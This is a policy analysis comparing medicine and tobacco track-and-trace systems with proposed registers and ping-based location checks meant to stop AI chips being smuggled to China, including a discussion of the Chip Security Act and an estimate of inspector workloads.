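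### Why are there so few confirmed fakes?

The most favorable explanation for the low European count is that the system deters counterfeiters. The European Commission argues that codes and seals make falsification harder and more expensive, so illegal products remain in illegal markets. Most of the fakes authorities find are indeed outside the legal supply chain. Ireland's medicines regulator, HPRA, detained more than 750,000 units of illegal medicines in 2025, counting individual tablets and capsules, though not all were necessarily fake.

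That pattern would also appear if the legal chain had never contained many fakes. Every national authority that answered the Commission's survey considered its supply chain safe before the EU rules took effect, and wholesalers and pharmacists agreed. They may be biased, since they were judging their own earlier work. But the 30 potential cases in the six years to 2016 do not suggest a large problem either, unless most fakes went unnoticed.

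Fakes may also be getting through. The Commission acknowledges that some cases may have gone undetected during the long stabilization period and while users were still connecting to the system. Fakes can still be missed when scans are skipped. People also rarely report suspicious packs on their own initiative, which the Commission blames partly on unclear rules about who is responsible for reporting. These reports matter because a fake with a copied code that is still active passes the scan, so only a person who notices something wrong with the packaging or the pills can catch it.

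The number of cases detected doesn't show how well a regime catches counterfeits and smuggling, because it depends on both the number of attempts and the chance of catching each one. Two cases a year could mean that counterfeiters made two attempts and the system caught both, which would be excellent, or that it caught only two of 20, which would be alarming.

Deterrence seems most plausible for cheap, large-scale counterfeiting. A criminal who needs a different active code for every box will find it easier to sell on an unlicensed website, where nobody scans the boxes. Deterrence is less plausible for a few boxes of very expensive medicine. Collecting 50 usable codes is not much work if each box sells for thousands of euros, and national authorities consider costly cancer injections among the most likely targets.

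Testing packs at random could leave many fakes undetected. If a laboratory tested 30,000 randomly chosen packs that had passed their scans and found no fakes, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one pack in 10,000 was fake. The system handles roughly 10 billion packs a year, so there could still be up to a million fakes among them. Authorities would learn more per test by concentrating on expensive or scarce medicines, especially those that had passed through several wholesalers.

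Inspectors could also measure the chance of detection directly by presenting 300 pharmacies with dummy packs carrying codes that the repository already lists as used, and counting how many pharmacists stopped them. If 270 stopped them, the system would catch about 90 percent of such fakes at the pharmacy, and a low count of real cases would suggest that few counterfeiters were trying to sell packs with used codes there. If only 60 did, the same low count would be much weaker evidence of that. The test would not cover copied codes that are still active.

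## How far does the comparison with AI chips hold?

The comparison works best while chips pass from firm to firm, because the main danger, as with cigarettes, is that genuine goods reach the wrong buyer. It gets weaker once a chip is in use, because patients and smokers use up what they buy, while a chip works for years and its owner can resell it or run it for a customer on another continent.

### From the foundry to the scrap heap

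Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. A foundry such as TSMC forms the circuits on silicon wafers, and a packaging firm mounts and tests the finished chips. A server maker such as Supermicro or Lenovo installs several chips, often eight, in one server. The server may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it, often a cloud operator that rents out computing power.

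No public register follows these transfers, so most of the records are ordinary business files.

| Stage | What identifies the chip | Where the record stops |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packager | The identifier in the silicon | At the factory gate |
| Designer | The same identifier and, on recent chips, a secret key | At the first buyer, often a server maker |
| Server maker | The server's serial number, printed on a label | At the server maker's own customer |
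| Distributor and reseller | The label | At each firm's invoices, plus customs papers if the server crosses a border |
| Cloud operator | The label and the key | At the operator's inventory, which doesn't show who rents the chip |
| Repair | The label, which stays the same when a technician swaps a chip | At the repair firm's files |
| Later sale or lease | The label and the key | At a private contract |
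| Retirement | Whatever the last owner reports | Often at that report |

US rules partly cover the start of this chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for foundries and packagers, and a rule of November 2026 tightened the controls on both. These measures apply before a server is built, so they cannot show where it goes later.

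Nvidia has started to fill the gap itself. Customers install its Fleet Intelligence tool on their servers, and the tool sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

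### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. It most likely comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The report gives a median of 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a figure of 452,000, but this measures computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk's count of actual chips is 378,000. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median is about 660,000, or roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power.

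Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It counted the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, about 157,000 chips, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. It also estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. The two results roughly agree, though some of the same chips appear in both.

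The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. A list of 157,000 chips implies a total of about 196,000 if investigators and journalists have found 80 percent of them, and 1.57 million if they have found 10 percent. Epoch AI's middle assumption, 25 percent, draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not apply to chip smuggling.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for the same year, but this only weakly supports the CNAS figure because Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

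Customs figures are a more independent clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might how the two countries classify goods that pass through a third country. Like lot numbers, customs totals can show that something is wrong but not which units are missing.

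### Two prosecutions

A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. He and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips over about eight months, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China reports that he had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, which called the deal "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. A transaction record would have accurately shown a sale to a company in Texas.

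In the larger case, prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion in servers to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty that October (Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, and the case against the other two people remains unproven.

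According to the indictment, the group filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking replicas to deceive the server maker's own compliance staff. Fox News reports that they put serial-number labels on the replicas before a government inspection. Allen's written testimony to a House committee cites a 2024 press investigation that found other smugglers copying serial numbers for the same purpose. A server's label is therefore as easy to copy as a medicine's barcode. But while a drug counterfeiter copies the code to deceive the buyer, a chip smuggler copies the label to deceive the inspector, and the buyer has the real server.

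### Property by property

| Property | Medicines | Cigarettes | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many | Four big international companies and many smaller firms | Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market in 2024 |
| Units | About 10 billion packs a year in the EU system | Almost 200 billion EU codes by 2025 | Probably under 20 million a year |
| Price | About $2,900 a bottle in the Gilead case, usually far less | A few dollars a pack in many countries | About $25,000 for an H100 |
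| Does use consume it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawful resale | Between licensed firms, until a pharmacy dispenses it | Until a shop sells it | At any time while it works |
| Main risk | Fakes, then theft and diversion | Diversion and unpaid tax, with more fakes recently | Diversion |
| What the final holder wants | A medicine that works | A cheap smoke | If export rules bar it from buying, to stay hidden |

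The market share figure comes from Convergence Analysis and is dated, because Google's chips have since become a serious alternative. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A government could still register nearly all new AI chips by dealing with the handful of companies that make them.

Revenue gives a rough upper limit on the number of AI chips sold each year. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). At $25,000 a chip, that would be 4.3 million chips. The true number is probably lower, because newer chips cost more and the revenue includes networking equipment. Over a full year, with Google's chips added, the total is about 20 million at most, or one chip for every 500 packs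 in the European medicines system.

The high price of AI chips makes inspections affordable. A $100 inspection would cost many times more than a pack of cigarettes but adds only 0.4 percent to the price of an H100. High prices also make smuggling lucrative. In one case on Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips that originally cost some $50 million sold for more than $103 million, a markup of roughly $26,000 per chip. A smuggler with that margin can pay for shell companies, false invoices and a warehouse of replicas.

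Counterfeits are a smaller problem for AI chips than for medicines. A patient can't tell whether a pill contains the right ingredient, but an engineer will discover that an accelerator is fake as soon as she tries to run a program on it.

### No final scan

The European system for checking medicines works because each pack goes through a brief, predictable final step, in which a pharmacist hands it over and marks its code as used.

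A chip has no such event. Its working life begins when it is installed, and an old chip may still be worth stealing or diverting. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, went on sale in 2022, yet customers who renewed multiyear rentals of Hopper chips in late 2026 agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to remarks by Nvidia's finance chief reported in Observer. The temptation to sell a chip to a forbidden buyer can therefore grow after the first owner has passed every check. Some US companies with Chinese owners have leased or sold advanced chips on to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

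Someone would have to keep confirming that each chip is at its recorded location. The volume of data is manageable. One automatic check a month on each of 50 million chips would come to 600 million checks a year, about 4 percent of the traffic in the European medicines system. Physical inspections would be harder to do at that scale, because a person has to travel to each site.

Retirement is harder to track because an owner could report shredding 500 old chips and sell them instead. The tobacco treaty requires an official to supervise the destruction of old cigarette-making machines, and a similar rule would suit AI chips. The chips have much more in common with the machines than with cigarettes, since they are relatively few, expensive and long-lasting, and governments care about what they can produce.

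Repairs also need careful tracking. If a technician replaces a failed chip, the server keeps its label but contains a different chip, and the old chip may be repairable. A register that listed only servers would not show the replacement, just as the record of a sealed medicine case does not show that a bottle inside was swapped.

### A code that can answer back

Unlike a printed code, which anyone can photograph and copy, a chip can hold a secret key, a long number that stays inside the silicon. To check the chip, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip uses the key to compute a signature for that number, and the server tests the signature with a matching public key. A recorded reply won't pass a later check, because each check uses a new random number.

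A nonworking replica would fail this test whatever its label. A smuggler could try forwarding the question over the internet to the real chip in China, but the reply would take longer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. According to AI Frontiers, a smuggler can slow a reply but cannot speed it up. A slower reply makes the range of possible locations suspiciously large.

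Much of the hardware needed to track chips already exists. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that advanced chips can prove their identity to a remote server and that engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100s. But according to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence offers cryptographic proof only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the older Hopper generation.

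The key is also secure only if it can't be extracted from the chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key sits directly on the chip and is very difficult to remove. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may still be able to extract it. An ordinary computer at the approved address could then use the key to impersonate a chip that had been taken out of the country. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware "fingerprint" instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of how well it would work with millions of chips and determined opponents.

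The clearest advantage chips have over drugs and tobacco is that their identifiers are harder to copy. A counterfeiter can copy a medicine's code with a phone, but extracting the key from a chip takes a laboratory and has to be repeated for every chip.

### Who is using the chip?

A drug has to physically reach the person who takes it, but a company can train an AI model on chips in another country by renting them over the internet, without owning or importing them.

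For years, American export rules mostly did not restrict remote access to chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that supplying computing power was not an export, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the customer. Epoch AI's smuggling figures therefore exclude chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

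Since November 19, 2026, a new rule has required a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will give a company based in China, or one with a Chinese parent, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed at a foreign data center if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

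Suppose an operator in Norway lawfully owns 2,000 H100s. In January it rents 300 of them to a Chinese company, and in June it raises the number to 900. The operator now needs a license, but no chip has moved or changed owner. A perfect transfer register would show nothing new, and every chip would pass a location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

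This objection is right that location data can't show who rents the chips, so authorities need a separate record of that. Location data are still useful, because smugglers still move chips physically. The tobacco treaty offers a partial precedent for the second record, because it requires firms to find out who their customers are and whether their orders are plausible. Under the new chip rule, suppliers are likewise expected to ask whether a foreign data center's customers have Chinese owners, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. A shell company can defeat both checks by hiding its real owner.

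A company may also be able to avoid the limit by splitting its work. The limit applies to the total computing power at one data center, or at several that share workloads. If a company rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, each operator would be under the limit, and none would know about the others.

### Which lessons carry over?

Most alerts about chips could be real, unlike those in Europe's medicine system, because diverted chips are far more common than fake medicines. Suppose a register covers a million chips and 3 percent of them have been diverted, the share Epoch AI estimates for the world's computing power. If each diverted chip sets off one alert, 30,000 alerts are real. If the other 970,000 chips are checked monthly and 0.08 percent of checks give a false alert, they cause about 9,300 false alerts a year, so about three alerts in four are real. The false-alert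 rate might well be 2 percent, because chips will often fail to respond when they are switched off or a network is down. About one alert in nine would then be real, still far more than the estimated one in 56,000 for the medicine system.

Investigators also have to work in the opposite direction to find smuggled chips. A country that seizes smuggled cigarettes has lost tax on them, so its customs officers want to know where they came from. China gains from the chips that reach it, and selling them there is not illegal, according to Epoch AI. American investigators therefore can't expect Chinese customs officers to scan servers and ask where they came from. They have to visit the place where a chip is supposed to be and check whether it is there.

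The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be to account for AI chips. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there, Tom's Hardware reports. An outside inspector with a list of the individual chips could test that claim.

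The other lessons mostly depend on how the chip trade is organized.

| Lesson from drugs or tobacco | For chips | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records may omit the location | Carries over, and matters more | Export rules depend on the country, and a lease can move a chip without a sale |
| One silent firm can stop a trace | Carries over | Many resellers are abroad, where US officials have less power to demand answers |
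| Recording the intended market exposes diversion | Carries over in part | It reveals a chip in the wrong country but not a remote user |
| One code for a whole case saves work | Carries over, with the same risk | A server's label stands for all its chips, even if someone has removed them |
| A check at the end catches copied codes | Weakens | A smuggled chip is genuine, and there is no end |
| Each firm has to wait for its suppliers to be ready | Weakens | A handful of makers supply almost all the chips |
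| Small firms struggle with the cost | Weakens | There are far fewer units, each is expensive, and software can do routine checks |
| A seller that profits from diversion should not control the evidence | Carries over | Chipmakers, like cigarette makers, get paid before the goods go astray |

Nvidia sells the chips and, through its own tool, also collects the data on where they are, which the tobacco treaty would forbid. Its records may be accurate, and nobody else has comparable ones. But TechRadar reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement to use the tool or what will happen to customers who refuse. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge how much the tool will catch.

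## What would a transfer register for AI chips need?

A transfer register would need reports from everyone who sells or holds a chip and regular checks that each chip is at its registered location. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would require the checks but make keeping a record optional. Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposes mandatory reports but expects that chips will not be required to have tracking features.

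### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (2025), from the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needs to be confident that exported chips don't end up with the Chinese military.

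In early December 2026, House and Senate leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, people familiar with the talks told the reporter Maggie Eastland. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. Its final text was not yet public. Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal, but the law may differ from the version Huizenga filed on June 28 (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

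The June text covers chips and computers for AI data centers. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for each one that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip.

| Mechanism | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the approved site | A holder who knows the date can fill the racks with replicas |
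| Attestation | A US company, or another firm Commerce considers reliable, confirms that it can account for all its chips | Commerce relies on the firm's word |
| Ping-based check | A trusted server times the chip's reply | A chip that is switched off can't reply |
| Other methods | Anything that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method |

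Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept attestations from an American cloud company in Norway but require pings from a little-known operator in Southeast Asia.

If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by July 29, 2027, propose regulations by September 27 and issue a final rule by the end of the year. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Huizenga's office, allowed only 180 days. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, co-authored by Avellar, offers a choice of methods that governments could introduce in about a year, so the later deadline may be technically realistic. The drug and tobacco regimes suggest that writing the rules will take longer. The European Commission took more than four and a half years to publish the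 details of its medicine checks.

Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, possibly until the end of 2030, because Commerce has two years to study them and may then take up to two more to require them.

### Reporting each transfer

Convergence Analysis proposes requiring makers to register every high-end chip and requiring anyone who transfers one to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. American organizations must already report transfers of certain military goods under the arms-export rules. Registration would be easy to enforce because two or three American companies sell most of the chips.

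Transfers abroad are harder. A reseller in Malaysia who sold to a company in Indonesia would have to report the sale to Washington. The group suggests expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule so that the United States could block sales by American suppliers, including sales of future chips, to firms that refuse to report. This would worry a reseller who hopes to stay in business, but not a shell company that needs only one shipment. The group also expects US allies to object to the surveillance. It says the president could order BIS to create the register but would need Congress to fund it.

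Commerce could build much of this register under the June text of the Chip Security Act. The department may record each exported chip's location and current end user, and may demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that Congress should make the record mandatory. The record should also keep old entries. If Commerce replaced an entry each time a chip changed hands, an investigator would see the latest holder but not the reseller who supplied the chip.

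### What can a location check show?

In their October 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location verification: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can rely on satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return.

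The CSET researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. For instance, a smuggler could probably pass a video inspection by filming a warehouse of replicas.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, though this result depends on the range of costs and smuggling tactics in the simulation. CSET still recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on a suspicious ping.

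Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he considers it "unknowable" how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He also warns that pings have serious limitations.

The location check, which times a chip's replies to a trusted server, works much better for a chip in Norway than for one near the Chinese border. Suppose a data center is 100 kilometers from that border, with a trusted server next door. At the speed of signals in optical fiber, a reply must arrive within one millisecond to rule out a chip across the border. Network equipment adds delay, and if it adds two milliseconds, a chip that has never moved will look as if it could be in China.

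Pings also can't track a chip in transit, because a server has no power or network connection while it passes from the server maker to a distributor and a reseller. Many diversions happen at this stage. A transfer register covers it, and pings can track the chip once an operator has installed the server. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* likewise recommends combining checks based on signal delay with a central registry.

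### Who must report, and from when?

The March version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to make companies report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" this duty but does not have to. If Commerce includes it, companies will have to report any evidence of tampering and any chip they cannot account for, even without proof of smuggling.

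The Commerce Department would decide who has to report, after seeking public comment. An August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), placed the duty on companies with an export license or other authorization. That would miss much of the trade, because an exporter may know only its first customer. Records in the American medicine traces also omitted logistics companies that stored and shipped the goods without owning them. A chip register would need reports from the seller, the buyer, and any warehouse that holds the chips in between.

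Another gap is that the June text doesn't direct Commerce to apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States. The Texas businessman who agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo could have received them without a tracking mechanism, and he had no reason to ask for one before smuggling them out. A register could close this gap by also recording domestic sales, from the factory until an operator installs the chips.

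Small holders should have to report from the first day. FDA exempts pharmacies with few staff, but a similar rule for chips would help smugglers, since a shell company may have no staff at all. If the rule instead exempted anyone with fewer than 64 chips, 112 shell companies could acquire 63 each, or about 7,000 in total, without reporting. At $25,000 a chip, 63 chips cost about $1.6 million, and filling in a web form is a small burden for a company that can spend that much. A small university might reasonably get extra time to set up automatic pings, as long as it and the seller report the purchase at once.

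The bill exempts some products, including chips not designed or marketed for data centers. The security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia processors on internet addresses that appeared to be in China, and 1,156 of them were RTX 4090 cards, a gaming product that the US has restricted since 2023 (The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026)). Lava cautioned that an address doesn't prove where a processor is or that anyone broke the law. But if its sample is any guide, a register limited to data-center chips would leave out about a quarter of the processors that interest investigators. Including gaming cards would mean registering far more products and millions of ordinary buyers, which is a good reason to start without them.

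### Who issues the identities and keeps the data?

In the EU, outside bodies issue the codes for cigarettes, but chips already leave the factory with identifiers, so a new issuer would add little. The factory could send its list of identifiers to the register as an independent count of chips, and the designer could send the matching public keys.

Under the June text, the security requirements don't apply to companies that only manufacture chips. But the text lets Commerce demand information for its record from anyone involved in manufacturing, so the department could probably still ask a foundry for its count.

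The register also has to link each chip to its server and update the link after a repair.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already track processors for US government audits, according to Eastland. Under the conflict-of-interest test, Nvidia should not hold the only copy of the records, because it earns money from chips that smugglers later divert. The EU tobacco system offers a workable compromise in which companies keep their own databases and officials have a full copy.

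An official register would be an obvious target for spies, though ordinary monitoring tools already leak some of the same information. Lava's worldwide sample of more than 12,000 processors at nearly 300 organizations came from monitoring pages that anyone could open. A register could reduce the risk by keeping customers' names in a separate database from chip identifiers and locations, so that someone who broke into one would not get both.

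### How would other countries use it?

A customs officer in Malaysia who opens a crate of servers needs to know whether the register lists them as being in Malaysia, but not their price or what else the buyer ordered. The register could automatically show the listed country and whether anyone has reported the chips missing, and an American official could review requests for names. The tobacco treaty's messaging service, by contrast, needs an official to answer even simple questions.

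Some countries restrict what data companies may send abroad. The June text requires Commerce to propose how its rules would apply in those countries and to be flexible where local law demands it. One option is for the host country to keep the detailed records of chips on its territory and send the register only the identifiers and the results of checks. American investigators would then have to ask the host government for the detailed records, so this arrangement suits countries that usually answer such requests.

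The United States could offer looser export rules in return. Commerce's report to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing those rules for countries whose imported chips have security mechanisms. A government that wants more chips would then have a reason to let inspectors in and answer their questions. China would have no such reason if the rules still barred it from buying the chips.

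### What happens after a mismatch?

Under the June text, if Commerce requires companies to report failed checks, it must first allow them "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. That phrase is as vague as "promptly" in the American drug law. Germany's early rule for medicine alerts was better, because any alert the maker had not explained within seven business days went to the authorities automatically.

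A chip register could do the same. Software would repeat a failed check over the next day, since a network fault may clear up. The operator would then have seven business days to explain why the chip had not responded, for example by showing that it had been sent for repair. If the operator gave no plausible explanation, BIS would send an inspector.

Inspectors should visit with little or no warning. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which a holder might be able to predict in time to move incriminating equipment. Inspectors should also test the chips' secret keys instead of reading the labels, because smugglers have put copied serial numbers on replicas.

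While the case is open, suppliers should not sell the holder more chips. For years, pharmacists in some European countries could dispense a medicine even after its scan failed, so an alert did not necessarily keep the medicine from the patient. Disabling the suspect chips remotely would be faster than stopping sales, but a false alert could then shut down a hospital's computers. The June text also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch.

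### Why a missing chip can raise no alert

A transfer register raises an alert when two reports conflict, such as when a seller reports 1,000 chips and the buyer reports 900, so it misses a sale that neither party reports. Suppose a reseller reports buying 1,000 chips on March 3, then ships them to a forbidden buyer on March 20, and neither of them reports it. The register would contain only the accurate record of the reseller's purchase. A year later it would still list him as the holder, just as it would if the chips were in his warehouse.

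The register needs a deadline to detect missing chips. It could require every chip to answer its first ping within 90 days of its sale to the reseller, unless the reseller shows an inspector that the chip is still in stock. The 1,000 chips would then trigger alerts on June 1. The deadline would work just as well if the reseller had reported a false sale to an accomplice, because the accomplice would not have the chips either. Regular pings after installation detect chips that someone removes later.

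### How many alerts, and how many inspectors?

The following example uses round numbers to show how the workload depends on the error rate. They are assumptions, not measurements.

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Chips covered outside the United States | 5 million |
| New chips a year | 2 million |
| Transfers a year, at three per new chip | 6 million |
| Location checks a year, at one per chip per month | 60 million |
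| New chips that smugglers divert | 1 percent, or 20,000 a year |
| Diverted chips that fail a check | 90 percent, or 18,000 |
| False alerts that staff can clear without a visit | 95 percent |
| Alerts that one inspector can resolve a year | 1,000 (50 visits, with 20 alerts at each site) |

The diversion rate is uncertain. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the diversion in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA, but that figure excludes undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate of diversion corresponds to about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power.

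Let e be the share of transfer records and location checks that wrongly trigger an alert. Together there are 66 million records and checks a year, so:

**false alerts = e × 66 million**

**inspectors = (18,000 + 5% of false alerts) ÷ 1,000**

| Error rate (e) | False alerts a year | Real alerts a year | Share that are real | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,600 | 18,000 | 73% | 19 |
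| 0.1% | 66,000 | 18,000 | 21% | 22 |
| 1% | 660,000 | 18,000 | 2.7% | 51 |
| 5% | 3.3 million | 18,000 | 0.5% | 183 |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, 12 percent of alerts would be real if smugglers diverted 0.5 percent of new chips, and 45 percent would be real if they diverted 3 percent. These shares are lower than in the earlier example of a million chips because this one counts only the chips diverted in a single year.

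Clearing false alerts remotely makes the biggest difference when errors are common. At an error rate of 1 percent, BIS would need 678 inspectors instead of 51 if every alert required a visit. Checking less often would also reduce false alerts. With one check every three months and an error rate of 0.1 percent, there would be 26,000 false alerts a year, and 41 percent of all alerts would be real. Slower detection matters little for chips already in China, which BIS is unlikely to get back. It matters more for stopping the next shipment, but a smuggling ring that kept shipping for eight months, as the Texas group did, would still face at least two rounds of checks.

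Without location checks, the register would have only the 6 million transfer records. An error rate of 0.1 percent would produce 6,000 false alerts, and no chip whose holder reported nothing would trigger a real alert.

If an inspector costs $300,000 a year with travel, 22 inspectors would cost $6.6 million, or $1.32 for each chip covered, and 183 would cost about $11 a chip. These figures leave out office staff and what companies spend on their own systems. But BIS has to hire the inspectors first, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. CSIS, in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, raised the question of whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. Here they could not fully replace it, because somebody still has to visit the site or question the holder after each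 real alert.

### Is it feasible, and what would it cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposes the bill. In March 2026, it called the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). It also called the security features complex and costly and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips.

Supporters reply that software can do most of the tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that companies could use ping-based checks on a large scale, and that Nvidia agrees it can build them in software. Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, that tracking was technically doable, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence at some foreign data centers is stronger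 evidence, because the company is now using a form of tracking itself.

The feasibility objection is also weaker against the June text, which doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes and would let it accept on-site audits. As the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out, audits would suit data centers that operators keep off the internet for security. SIA's objection that the mechanisms are untested is stronger. Nobody has published results from checking millions of chips whose holders are trying to cheat, and the error rate in such a system could be closer to 5 percent than to 0.1 percent.

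The bill doesn't require real-time tracking, which Tech Policy Press says is not feasible on a large scale because it would need extensive infrastructure and international cooperation. A monthly ping needs much less infrastructure, but cooperation is harder to do without, since an inspector can't enter a Malaysian data center just because a chip there has stopped replying.

### Would foreign buyers trust the chips?

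Foreign governments may not want hardware that reports to the United States. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" with its H20 chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the regulator said American AI experts had claimed Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Buyers in other countries may have similar worries, though the regulator's statement is not independent evidence of a backdoor.

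The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the June text, under which nothing "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch or meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. The text does not prohibit Commerce from requiring a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. A clear ban would reassure buyers more.

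The fund also stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. This would do more to reassure a buyer who fears giving Washington direct access to its data center than one who objects to Washington knowing the chips' locations at all, since the Commerce Department could demand the locations for its record.

### Would American companies lose sales?

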